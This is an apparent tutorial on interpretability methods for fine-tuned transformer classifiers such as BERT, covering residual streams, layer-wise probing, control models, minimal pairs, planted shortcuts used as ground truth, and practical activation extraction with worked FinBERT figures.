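# Analysing the activations of fine-tuned transformer classifiers

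## How a transformer classifier is built and what its activations are

A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns texts labels from a fixed set, such as "toxic" and "harmless". Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text, typically a small model such as BERT, and train it further on examples that people have labelled for the task. To get from a text to a label, the network computes a long series of vectors, called activations or hidden states. Activation analysis means recording these vectors, working out what information they hold, and finding out which of that information affects the label.

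Researchers were studying these vectors before BERT. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many researchers between 2016 and 2019 trained small classifiers on the activations of larger networks to see whether they could recover word classes, semantic roles or sentence length. BERT appeared midway through this period and became a standard subject. In later work, known as mechanistic interpretability, researchers studied the computation itself and ran experiments that altered it.

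*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, activation vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). It is much smaller than current general-purpose models, but it has all the parts that matter here.

### From a sentence to eight vectors

A classifier with two labels, negative and positive, might be given the sentence "I hate this so much!" A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], at the end. *Behind the pipeline*, a Hugging Face tutorial, shows that this sentence becomes 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102, which stand for [CLS], "I", "hate", "this", "so", "much", "!"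 and [SEP].

Each number corresponds to one row of a table with 30,522 rows and 768 columns, which holds about 23 million of BERT's 110 million parameters. BERT adds two vectors to that row, one for the token's position in the sequence and one for its segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text in tasks that compare two. The sum is the token's embedding, the vector it starts with.

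[CLS] is always the first token and belongs to the first segment, so its starting vector is the same for every input. Any information about the sentence in the final [CLS] vector must therefore come from the other tokens.

### Twelve layers of additions

Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). Each block computes a vector for every token and adds it to what is already there. Write $h_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ for the embeddings. Leaving out one complication for the moment, the update is

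$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Unrolled over 12 layers, the final activation is the embedding plus 24 additions:

$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\big(\text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In this account, the stream does no processing itself. Blocks read from it and write to it, and what one block writes stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

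An attention block consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head moves information between token positions. From each token's activation it computes three short vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that the head gives to token $s$ when it updates token $t$ depends on how well the query of $t$ matches the key of $s$:

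$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s.$$

The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If a head gives [CLS] a weight of 0.7 on "hate" and spreads the other 0.3 over the other tokens, then seven tenths of what the head adds to the [CLS] vector comes from the value vector of "hate". For an eight-token sentence, each head produces an 8 × 8 grid of these weights.

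The MLP block moves nothing between tokens. It applies the same transformation at every position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, $\sigma$ acts on each of the 3,072 separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 768. In BERT, $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth function that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs. These matrices hold about half of BERT-base's weights. But only heads carry information from one position to another, so any information about the words must pass through at least one head to reach [CLS].

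The complication is layer normalisation. This operation takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. In BERT it comes after each addition, an arrangement that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN:

$$h'_\ell = \text{LN}\big(h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \text{LN}\big(h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

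BERT's residual stream is a sum that the model rescales 24 times. For example, a stream with four coordinates, normalised with gains of 1 and offsets of 0, might start as (1, 1, −1, −1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a block adds (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum is (2, 0, 0, −2), which normalisation turns into (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). This shrinks the original vector's contribution to 0.71 of its former size, although the block subtracted nothing. If the block instead adds (1, 1, −1, −1), the sum is twice the starting vector, and normalisation returns the starting vector.

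An analyst can still split a BERT activation into contributions from individual blocks by recording the standard deviation used in each normalisation for a given input and holding it constant. Each normalisation is then a linear rescaling. Adding up the raw block outputs without accounting for this rescaling gives the wrong answer.

### From the [CLS] vector to a probability

Layer 12 outputs eight vectors of 768 numbers, one per token, and the classifier uses only the [CLS] token's vector. Devlin and colleagues call this final activation $C$ and feed it to a single linear layer, the classification head (unrelated to attention heads). With $K$ labels, the head is a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and 768 columns, and the label probabilities are $\text{softmax}(CW^\top)$.

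The code that most people run has an extra step. In Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, the head sits on a "pooled output", which is $C$ after one more linear layer and a tanh function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

$$p = \tanh(W_p C + b_p), \qquad z = W p + b.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one raw score per label. The vector $C$ comes one step before $p$, the vector that the head multiplies, so any claim about "the classifier's input" should specify $C$ or $p$.

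For "I hate this so much!" the Hugging Face tutorial gives logits of 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. They come from DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT-base with the same vector width, which its developers fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$P(\text{negative}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{neg}}-z_{\text{pos}})}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7.5156}} \approx 0.9995.$$

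In BERT's head, the logit difference equals $(w_{\text{neg}}-w_{\text{pos}})\cdot p$ plus a constant, where $w_{\text{neg}}$ and $w_{\text{pos}}$ are the two rows of $W$. The label therefore depends on a single direction in the 768-dimensional space of $p$, and a change in $p$ at right angles to that direction does not affect it. When the classifier is nearly certain, effects are easier to see in the logits than in the probabilities. For example, an experiment that cut the logit difference from 7.5 to 5.5 would lower the probability only from 0.9995 to 0.9960.

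### What pretraining and fine-tuning change

Pretraining sets almost all of the weights. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the masked-word task, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a [MASK] symbol. Because [MASK] never occurs in later use, it replaces another 10% with a random token and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. In the next-sentence task, the model uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text.

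Fine-tuning starts from those weights. The developer discards the output layers for the pretraining tasks and attaches a new head with random values. With two labels that head has 2 × 768 weights and 2 offsets, 1,538 numbers in all. Training then runs on labelled examples and adjusts every weight in the model to raise the probability of the correct label: embeddings, all 144 heads, all 12 MLP blocks, the pooling layer and the new head. For their benchmark tasks Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data only three times, with small step sizes. (Developers can also freeze the pretrained model and train just the head, in which case the activations stay exactly as pretraining left them.)

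The head is the only new part, but fine-tuning can change the rest of the model too, and nothing in the procedure determines where in the 12 layers the task-specific changes will occur. Devlin and colleagues warn that $C$ is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning, since pretraining shaped it for next-sentence prediction. When a classifier is compared with the pretrained model it came from, a large difference between their [CLS] vectors may therefore be due as much to that starting point as to the new task.

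### Decoder models classify from the last token

BERT is an encoder, so each token's activation can depend on every other token in the text, before or after it. GPT-2 is a decoder, built to predict the next word, so each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "I hate this so much!", for example, GPT-2's activation at "hate" is the same however the sentence ends. A token at the front would be useless for classification in GPT-2, because its activation couldn't contain any information about the text that follows.

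In a decoder, only the last token can draw on the whole text, so classifiers made from decoders apply the linear head there. Programs process texts in batches and fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation explains that the code must therefore find the last token that is not padding, and that it takes the last position in each row if the model's settings do not define a padding token. An analyst who stores activations must select the same position as the classifier, or the stored vectors will be ones that the head never receives.

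The smallest GPT-2 has the same number of layers and heads and the same vector width as BERT-base, but it normalises the input to each block and not the residual stream itself. Its stream is therefore exactly the sum of the embeddings and the block outputs, until a final normalisation before the head. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) draws the two designs side by side, one for BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and the other for GPT-2.

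### Counting the parts, and two meanings of "neuron"

BERT-base offers the following objects for study.

| Object | Per layer | In all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 12 | 144 |
| Coordinates of the residual stream, at one token | 768 | 9,216 |
| MLP units, at one token | 3,072 | 36,864 |

The Hugging Face library returns hidden states as 13 sets of vectors, one for the embedding output and one for each of the 12 layers. The embedding output is entry 0 and the last layer's output is entry 12, so it is easy to be off by one when reporting a layer number. For the eight-token example, the 13 sets contain 79,872 numbers. As explained above, the [CLS] vector in entry 0 is the same for every text, so it contains no information about any of them.

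"Neuron" can mean any coordinate of an activation vector or, more narrowly, one of the 3,072 units inside an MLP block. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trace the wider use to research on language-processing models and the narrower one to part of mechanistic interpretability. They follow the wider use and count 9,216 neurons at the [CLS] position. The narrower use would give 36,864 at that position, inside the MLP blocks.

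The disagreement reflects a difference between the MLP block and the residual stream. Inside the MLP block, the function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so the individual units are natural objects to study. Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical outputs but different values in every coordinate. If so, a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction in the stream, and there is no special reason to expect it to line up with coordinate 308.

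This argument is only approximately right for BERT because it leaves out layer normalisation. BERT normalises the residual stream itself and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, which ties the model to its particular axes to some degree. Single coordinates of BERT's stream are therefore reasonable to examine, though they are a weaker choice of unit than they look.

### A correct label and the reason for it

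If angry reviews in a training set usually contain an exclamation mark and friendly ones seldom do, the mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A classifier that responds only to "!" would rely on this shortcut, while one that responds only to the word "hate" would not.

| Text | Correct label | "hate" rule | "!" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
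| I hate this so much! | negative | negative | negative |
| I love this so much. | positive | positive | positive |
| I love this so much! | positive | positive | negative |
| I would hate to miss this. | positive | negative | positive |

Both classifiers are right on the first two texts and would get a perfect score on a test set of such texts, though neither detects sentiment as a reader understands it. The probabilities don't expose the fault, since either rule could produce 0.9995. Someone who already suspected the exclamation mark could write the third text and catch the fault from outputs alone, which takes little effort and is well worth doing. But this doesn't work for cues that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues make the general point that results on a finite test set do not establish the mechanism that produced them.

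Looking inside does not settle the matter at a glance either. Both cues are in the text, so the activations may well carry both, including one that has no effect on the label. That is why the analysis has to ask four separate questions, here put for the exclamation mark:

- What is present? Can one tell from the [CLS] activation at a given layer whether the text contained a "!"? Researchers usually check with a probe, a small classifier trained on stored activations.
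- What changed? The pretrained model may have carried the same information already. Only a comparison with it can show whether fine-tuning added the information, strengthened it or left it alone.
- What parts does the activation consist of? The information might sit in one neuron, lie along one direction that mixes many neurons, or share its direction with something unrelated.
- What does the classifier use? If one replaces the relevant part of the activation with its value from a text without a "!", an experiment called activation patching, do the logits move?

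## Setting up a study: the classifier, the comparison models and the inputs

The analyst first has to choose a suitable task. All four questions also require comparisons, so the analyst has to train several other models and build inputs that differ only in the property of interest. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later because they can't be detected from the stored activations.

### Choosing a classifier

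Small classifiers built for one domain are convenient to study. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral for a company's share price. An analyst can pick one logit difference, such as positive minus neutral, and track it through every experiment. The training set had 3,101 sentences, and fine-tuning the whole model took 332 seconds on one GPU of the time. At that speed, training eight more copies takes about 45 minutes, so an analyst can routinely retrain the classifier on altered data.

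A short list of labels also makes internal parts easier to describe. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) plotted how the strength of one internal feature in a news-topic classifier related to the predicted probability of each topic. Some tasks also have a known rule to compare the classifier with. Search relevance, for example, has BM25, a long-established formula based on word counts. When a task has no such rule, as most don't, an analyst can plant one.

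Domain classifiers also have weaknesses as test beds, including noisy labels. Sixteen people with a background in finance or business annotated Araci's data and agreed unanimously on only 2,262 of the 4,845 sentences. The classifier's accuracy was 0.97 on those sentences and 0.86 on the full set. When such a classifier disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and an analyst may end up searching the activations for the cause of an error that the classifier didn't make. It helps to keep the agreement level with each text and to run the main analysis first on the texts with unanimous labels.

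Another weakness of fine-tuned classifiers is that they can rely on shortcuts. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Some tasks also need very little computation. For example, a comment counts as toxic if it contains one toxic phrase, so a classifier may label most comments correctly just by spotting words. Findings about such a classifier may not apply to tasks that depend on how words combine.

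*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations for short stories about people. It also trained probes on counts of three- to five-character sequences from the text, weighted by how rare each sequence is, to measure how much the surface text alone predicts. The same features can serve as a simple baseline for the fine-tuned classifier. If a model trained on them matches the classifier's accuracy, the task probably requires little beyond recognising words.

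### Comparison models

Suppose a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations recovers some property with 85% accuracy. Fine-tuning may have nothing to do with it.

The first comparison is with the **pretrained model**, the same network before fine-tuning. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, gave BERT pairs of concepts, such as a wheel and a car, to sort into three types of relation. A simple classifier trained on the pretrained model's frozen [CLS] vectors reached 79%, and the fine-tuned model reached 90%. Most of the information was therefore available before fine-tuning. However, the two figures come from different classifiers, because the fine-tuned model used its own head. Comparing the activations requires training the same kind of probe on both models.

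A difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models might come from further training of any sort. To control for this, *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) included four runs that continued BERT's original training on text from books, alongside eight fine-tuning runs for each task. A change that also appears in those four runs is not due to the task.

**Randomly initialised models.** A probe can pick up sentiment even from a network with random weights, because different words still get different vectors and the probe can learn which of them tend to occur in positive texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on pretrained BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically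 distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers.

The test itself is simple. With $B$ random models, let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's accuracy on the real model and $T_b$ its accuracy on random model $b$. The p-value, which is small when random models seldom do as well, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random models match the real one, $\hat p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 random models, the p-value for one layer can fall below 0.05. Testing 13 layers takes more models, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 13, which gives a threshold of 0.0038 that takes at least 259 random models to reach. These models need no training, so the computation required is 259 passes over the texts.

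A variant keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises only the blocks above them. This separates what the layers computed from what was already in the embeddings, which can matter a great deal. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older, pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for verb tense. In the simplest network, probe accuracy was 84% when training started from pretrained word vectors and 60% when it started from random ones, so the task had contributed much less than the word vectors.

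One useful comparison model is a fresh copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same texts with their labels randomly shuffled. This copy trains on the same vocabulary for the same number of steps, but can lower its training error only by memorising texts or exploiting chance patterns. If its activations shift in the same way as the real classifier's, the shift does not depend on the meaning of the labels. Memorising may also change the activations, so similarities between the two models are more informative than differences.

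"Shuffled-label control" also often means permuting the labels used to train the probe while leaving the network unchanged, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* and Gawin's study. This can reveal faults in the probing procedure, such as test texts leaking into training, but it cannot show what fine-tuning did. A study should specify which labels it shuffled.

**Several seeds.** A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that in BERT-type models the seed affects the initial weights, the order of the training examples and dropout (the random switching-off of values during training), and that the scheduling of work on the graphics processor adds further variation. Although only the new head starts out random in fine-tuning, results can still vary widely. *Persuasion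 Index* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.697 ± 0.139 over ten runs of RoBERTa, one of which failed completely on the positive class. An analyst who trains only one run could therefore end up studying a broken classifier. Five runs are a reasonable minimum, with a rule fixed in advance for discarding failed ones. Several runs also help when comparing models, since a difference between two models means little if two seeds of the same model differ as much.

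### Inputs that differ in one respect

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property under study. For example, in *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) built pairs of sentences for GPT-2 that differed only in the people's names, so any difference between the activations comes from the names.

The two texts should also have the same number of tokens. "I hate this so much!" and "I hate this so much." both have eight, counting [CLS] and [SEP], so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Deleting the exclamation mark would leave seven tokens and move [SEP] forward one position. Copying activations position by position would then mix up the effect of the mark with the effect of the shift.

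Classes need balancing because a probe can score well by always giving the most common answer. In Araci's data, 59% of the sentences are neutral, so 59% accuracy is no better than always answering "neutral". Gawin avoided this problem by taking 1,200 examples of each relation type. Balancing the property against the label is just as important. If 90% of the texts with an exclamation mark are negative, a probe trained to detect the mark may detect negative sentiment instead. Using equal numbers of all four combinations (mark or no mark, negative or positive) removes that possibility.

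Ravichander and colleagues held the probed property constant in the classifier's training data. They kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Without that comparison, 82% would have looked like evidence that the task relied on tense.

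Finally, some kinds of text should be kept out of training and used only for testing. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, so a probe can succeed by memorising settings or names. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* held out whole types of scenario, and Munigety tested on reworded prompts and names not used in training. Both members of a minimal pair should go in the same set.

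### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows which features an ordinary classifier uses, so there is no way to tell whether an analysis has found them. Planting a shortcut in the data provides a known answer to check the analysis against. Bastings and colleagues enlarged three data sets by 20% by adding copies of existing texts with artificial tokens inserted. The tokens alone determined the label of each copy. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the harder versions, a token affected the label only when a second one was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

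They then checked that the classifier had learned the rule. On a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, the BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which confirms that nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points, so a standard evaluation would have shown almost no sign of the shortcut.

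Made-up tokens with perfect reliability are an easy case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews instead, one actor in positive reviews and one in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify them. They measured the damage by putting each name into test reviews of the opposite class and averaging the loss of accuracy over the two classes. With the shortcut in 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 reviews, the loss was

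$$\tfrac12\big[(84.09-54.30)+(69.91-33.43)\big] \approx 33.1 \text{ points}.$$

At a frequency of 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even when the frequency was 0.1% and each name appeared in its usual class only 80% of the time, the loss was 4 points. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) likewise varied the strength of planted cues in Yelp reviews. Lowering the strength from 1 to 0.8 reduced the cue words' average contribution to BERT's score for the top rating from 1.58 to 0.53.

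An analyst can therefore start with a strong shortcut, confirm that the method finds it, and weaken it until the method fails. A method that misses a planted word should not be trusted with anything harder. Even if it finds the word, it may still miss subtler cues, such as writing style, that have no fixed place in the text.

### Extracting the activations

1. **Switch the model to evaluation mode.** Araci trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, which means that training randomly sets about a tenth of the affected values to zero. If dropout stays on, the same text gives different activations each time. Running one text twice and comparing the results exposes the mistake.

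2. **Tokenize as in training.** This includes the length limit. Araci's was 64 tokens, and a longer limit during analysis would give the model text that it would normally never receive.

3. **Fix the layer numbers.** Not every study counts the embedding output as layer 0. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, number the first transformer layer 0. In a 12-layer model their "60% depth" is int(0.6 × 11) = 6, which is layer 7 in the numbering used here. They also record vectors at several places inside each layer, so a layer number alone may not identify the activation.

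4. **Choose the pooling.** For claims about what reaches the head, the [CLS] activation is the right vector. But information can sit at other tokens for several layers before attention moves it to [CLS]. Averaging over tokens shows whether it is present elsewhere:

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, h_{\ell,t}}{\sum_t m_t},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens to include and 0 for the rest. Odonnat and colleagues exclude padding, [CLS] and all other special tokens. The attention mask that the Hugging Face tokenizer returns marks only the padding, so [CLS] and [SEP] need a mask of their own. Forgetting the padding is worse. "I hate this so much!" has six content tokens, and in a batch padded to 64 positions they would make up 9% of the average, a share that changes with the longest text in the batch. The mean has a drawback too: in a 200-token text, a one-token cue contributes half a percent of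 it. For a planted word it is worth saving the activation at the word's own position as well.

5. **Save the vectors with their context.** Each row needs the text's identifier, its label, the property under study, the model and seed, and the logits. For 10,000 inputs, pooled vectors from 13 layers come to 10,000 × 13 × 768 = 99.84 million numbers, or about 400 MB at four bytes each. Saving every token multiplies this by the length of the text:

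| What is saved, for 10,000 inputs | 4 bytes per number | 2 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled vector per layer | 0.40 GB | 0.20 GB |
| Every token, 64 per text | 25.6 GB | 12.8 GB |
| Every token, 512 per text | 204.5 GB | 102.2 GB |

6. **Rebuild the logits.** Passing the saved layer-12 [CLS] vectors through the pooling layer and the head should reproduce the classifier's logits, up to rounding. If it doesn't, the analyst has saved the wrong layer or token, or left dropout on.

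Training a separate classifier at each layer is different from extracting activations from one finished classifier. Araci attached the head to the [CLS] activation of each layer in turn and trained a classifier each time, with accuracy rising from 0.76 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 12. These accuracies measure how well a shortened network can learn the task, but don't show what information the layer 1 activations contain in the finished 12-layer classifier.

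### A plan for a complaint classifier

For example, a shop might train a classifier to sort customer messages into "complaint" and "other". It has 10,000 training messages, half of each kind, and each mentions one product. The analyst plants a shortcut by changing the product name to "Falcon" in 100 complaints. A second name, "Comet", goes into 50 complaints and 50 messages labelled "other", so it is unrelated to the label. The remaining messages keep their original product names, which vary. Falcon and Comet must each be a single token, which the analyst checks with the tokenizer.

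The inputs include "Comet" because networks also retain information that is irrelevant to their task. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter at random into artificial strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though the task didn't depend on it. Detecting "Falcon" in the complaint classifier with a probe would therefore show little unless the probe did worse on "Comet".

| Model | Copies | Explanation it tests |
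|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the planted shortcut | 5 seeds | The result belongs to a single run |
| Twin: same messages, but Falcon in 50 complaints and 50 others | 5 seeds | Any complaint classifier treats Falcon this way |
| Classifier trained on shuffled labels | 5 seeds | Any training on these texts has this effect |
| Pretrained BERT | 1 | The information was there before fine-tuning |
| Randomly initialised BERT | 259 | A probe can find the name in any network |

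At Araci's training speed, the 15 fine-tuning runs would take about four and a half hours. The test set has 5,000 new messages, again half of each kind, and 1,000 of them are about billing, a topic absent from training. Each of the 5,000 messages appears once with Falcon and once with Comet, for a total of 10,000 inputs. For example, "My Falcon arrived on Monday and works well" and "My Comet arrived on Monday and works well" are a pair, and both should be labelled "other". Pooled activations for the first 16 models in the table take up 6.4 GB. The random models' activations can be deleted as soon as their probes have run.

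Munigety wrote down hypotheses and possible outcomes before running the experiments, and the same discipline suits this plan. For each model, let $D$ be the average change in the logit difference, complaint minus other, when Falcon replaces Comet:

$$D = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}\Big[(z_{\text{complaint}}-z_{\text{other}})_i^{\text{Falcon}} - (z_{\text{complaint}}-z_{\text{other}})_i^{\text{Comet}}\Big].$$

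Each of the five classifiers with the shortcut should have a larger $D$ than any of the five twins. If the shortcut made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252, or about 0.004, because there are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. This check needs only outputs, so it comes before any work on activations. If it fails, the classifiers have probably not learned the shortcut, and the analyst should plant Falcon in more complaints and retrain.

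## Probing each layer for a property

A probe predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about the property. Fitting one probe per layer shows at which layer that information becomes available.

### Fitting one probe per layer

For the complaint classifier, the obvious first property to probe for is whether a message names Falcon. The analyst already has Falcon and Comet versions of 5,000 new messages, and adds a third version of each with an ordinary product name that is also one token long. One set of probes distinguishes the Falcon versions from the ordinary-name versions, and another distinguishes the Comet versions from the ordinary-name versions. Each message appears in both classes of a comparison, so a probe can tell the classes apart only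 by the name.

The analyst then splits the data by message, keeping all versions of a message in the same set. The 1,000 billing messages form a separate test set on an unfamiliar topic. The analyst divides the other 4,000 into 2,400 for training the probes, 800 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 800 for the main test. Diera and Scherp (2026) split their data in a similar way in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, where they probed three language models for relations between words, such as the opposition of "happy" and "sad". No word appeared in both their training pairs and their test pairs, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering individual words.

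Coordinates of an activation differ in scale, which would make a penalty on the probe's weights fall unevenly on them. The analyst therefore standardises each coordinate $j$:

$$\tilde x_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{s_j}.$$

The mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ come from the training part alone, so that no information about the test texts leaks into the probe's inputs. Diera and Scherp also set $s_j$ to at least $10^{-6}$ to avoid dividing by zero. The [CLS] activations in entry 0 need this because they never vary.

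The probe itself is a logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Training finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise the loss $J$:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\tilde x_i+b)}}, \qquad J(w,b) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ names Falcon and 0 if it doesn't. A text adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1, so confident errors add the most. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without it, a probe with 769 adjustable numbers can easily fit accidental patterns in 4,800 training activations. The analyst tries several values of $\lambda$ at each layer and keeps the one that does best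 on the validation messages. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value and uses a softmax.

The 13 test accuracies are plotted against depth, with chance at 50%. The [CLS] curve must start at exactly 50% because the [CLS] vector at entry 0 is the same for every input. If the curve starts higher, the analyst saved the wrong vector. At the name's position, a probe can succeed from entry 0 onwards because Falcon has its own embedding. This would be true in any BERT model, so it isn't evidence of anything specific to the complaint classifier.

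### FinBERT layer by layer

Araci published accuracies for all 12 layers of FinBERT:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Some of this pattern could be due to chance. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ test sentences has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Araci set aside 20% of the 4,845 sentences for testing, which is 969, so for layer 12

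$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{969}} \approx 0.011.$$

The standard error for layer 1 is 0.014. The 10-point gap between layers 1 and 12 is 5.7 times its standard error of 0.018, far too large to be due to chance. But the 2-point gap between layers 11 and 12 is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and the dip at layer 3 is no more reliable.

The table may be based on more sentences than that, because its layer-12 figures match results that Araci obtained elsewhere by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each of the 4,845 sentences once. If the table's figures all come from that procedure, the standard error for layer 12 would be 0.005, and the gap between layers 11 and 12 would be 2.8 standard errors. Both this calculation and the previous one treat the layers as if Araci had tested them on different sentences. Comparing the layers sentence by sentence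 would be more precise. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

Each row of the table comes from a separately trained network that ended at that layer, so the table isn't a probing curve. In the one-layer network, training could adapt layer 1 to feed the head directly, whereas in the finished classifier layer 1 feeds the 11 layers above it. Probing layer 1 of the finished classifier might therefore give a score higher or lower than 0.76. Araci also noted that a network cut off at a higher layer is larger and possibly more powerful, which could explain part of the rise.

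In another experiment, which comes closer to probing, Araci froze BERT and trained only the classification layer. Accuracy was 0.52, below the 0.59 from always answering "neutral". The new layer had probably barely moved from its random starting values, because training consisted of about 290 updates with a step size meant for adjusting a whole pretrained network. The loss was 1.04, close to the 1.10 of a classifier that gives all three labels equal probability. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the frozen activations held no information about sentiment. Logistic regression avoids this undertraining if the analyst runs it until the loss stops falling, because its loss has only one minimum.

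Summarising a curve in a single number can also mislead. Diera and Scherp computed a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by the accuracy $a_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}.$$

The centre of mass of the probing accuracies across layers, rescaled so that 0 is the first layer and 1 the last, stays near 0.5 whenever the accuracies are of similar size, wherever they peak. Araci's accuracies, for example, rise almost all the way to the last layer but have a centre of mass of 0.51. Diera and Scherp found values near 0.5 for every relation in all three models, and took this as a sign that the information sits mostly in the middle layers. Their confidence intervals for the position of the peak are more informative. They obtained these by bootstrapping, redrawing the test set many times with replacement and recomputing the peak each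 time. The intervals were wide, so the data did not single out one layer.

### Selectivity: how much the probe does by itself

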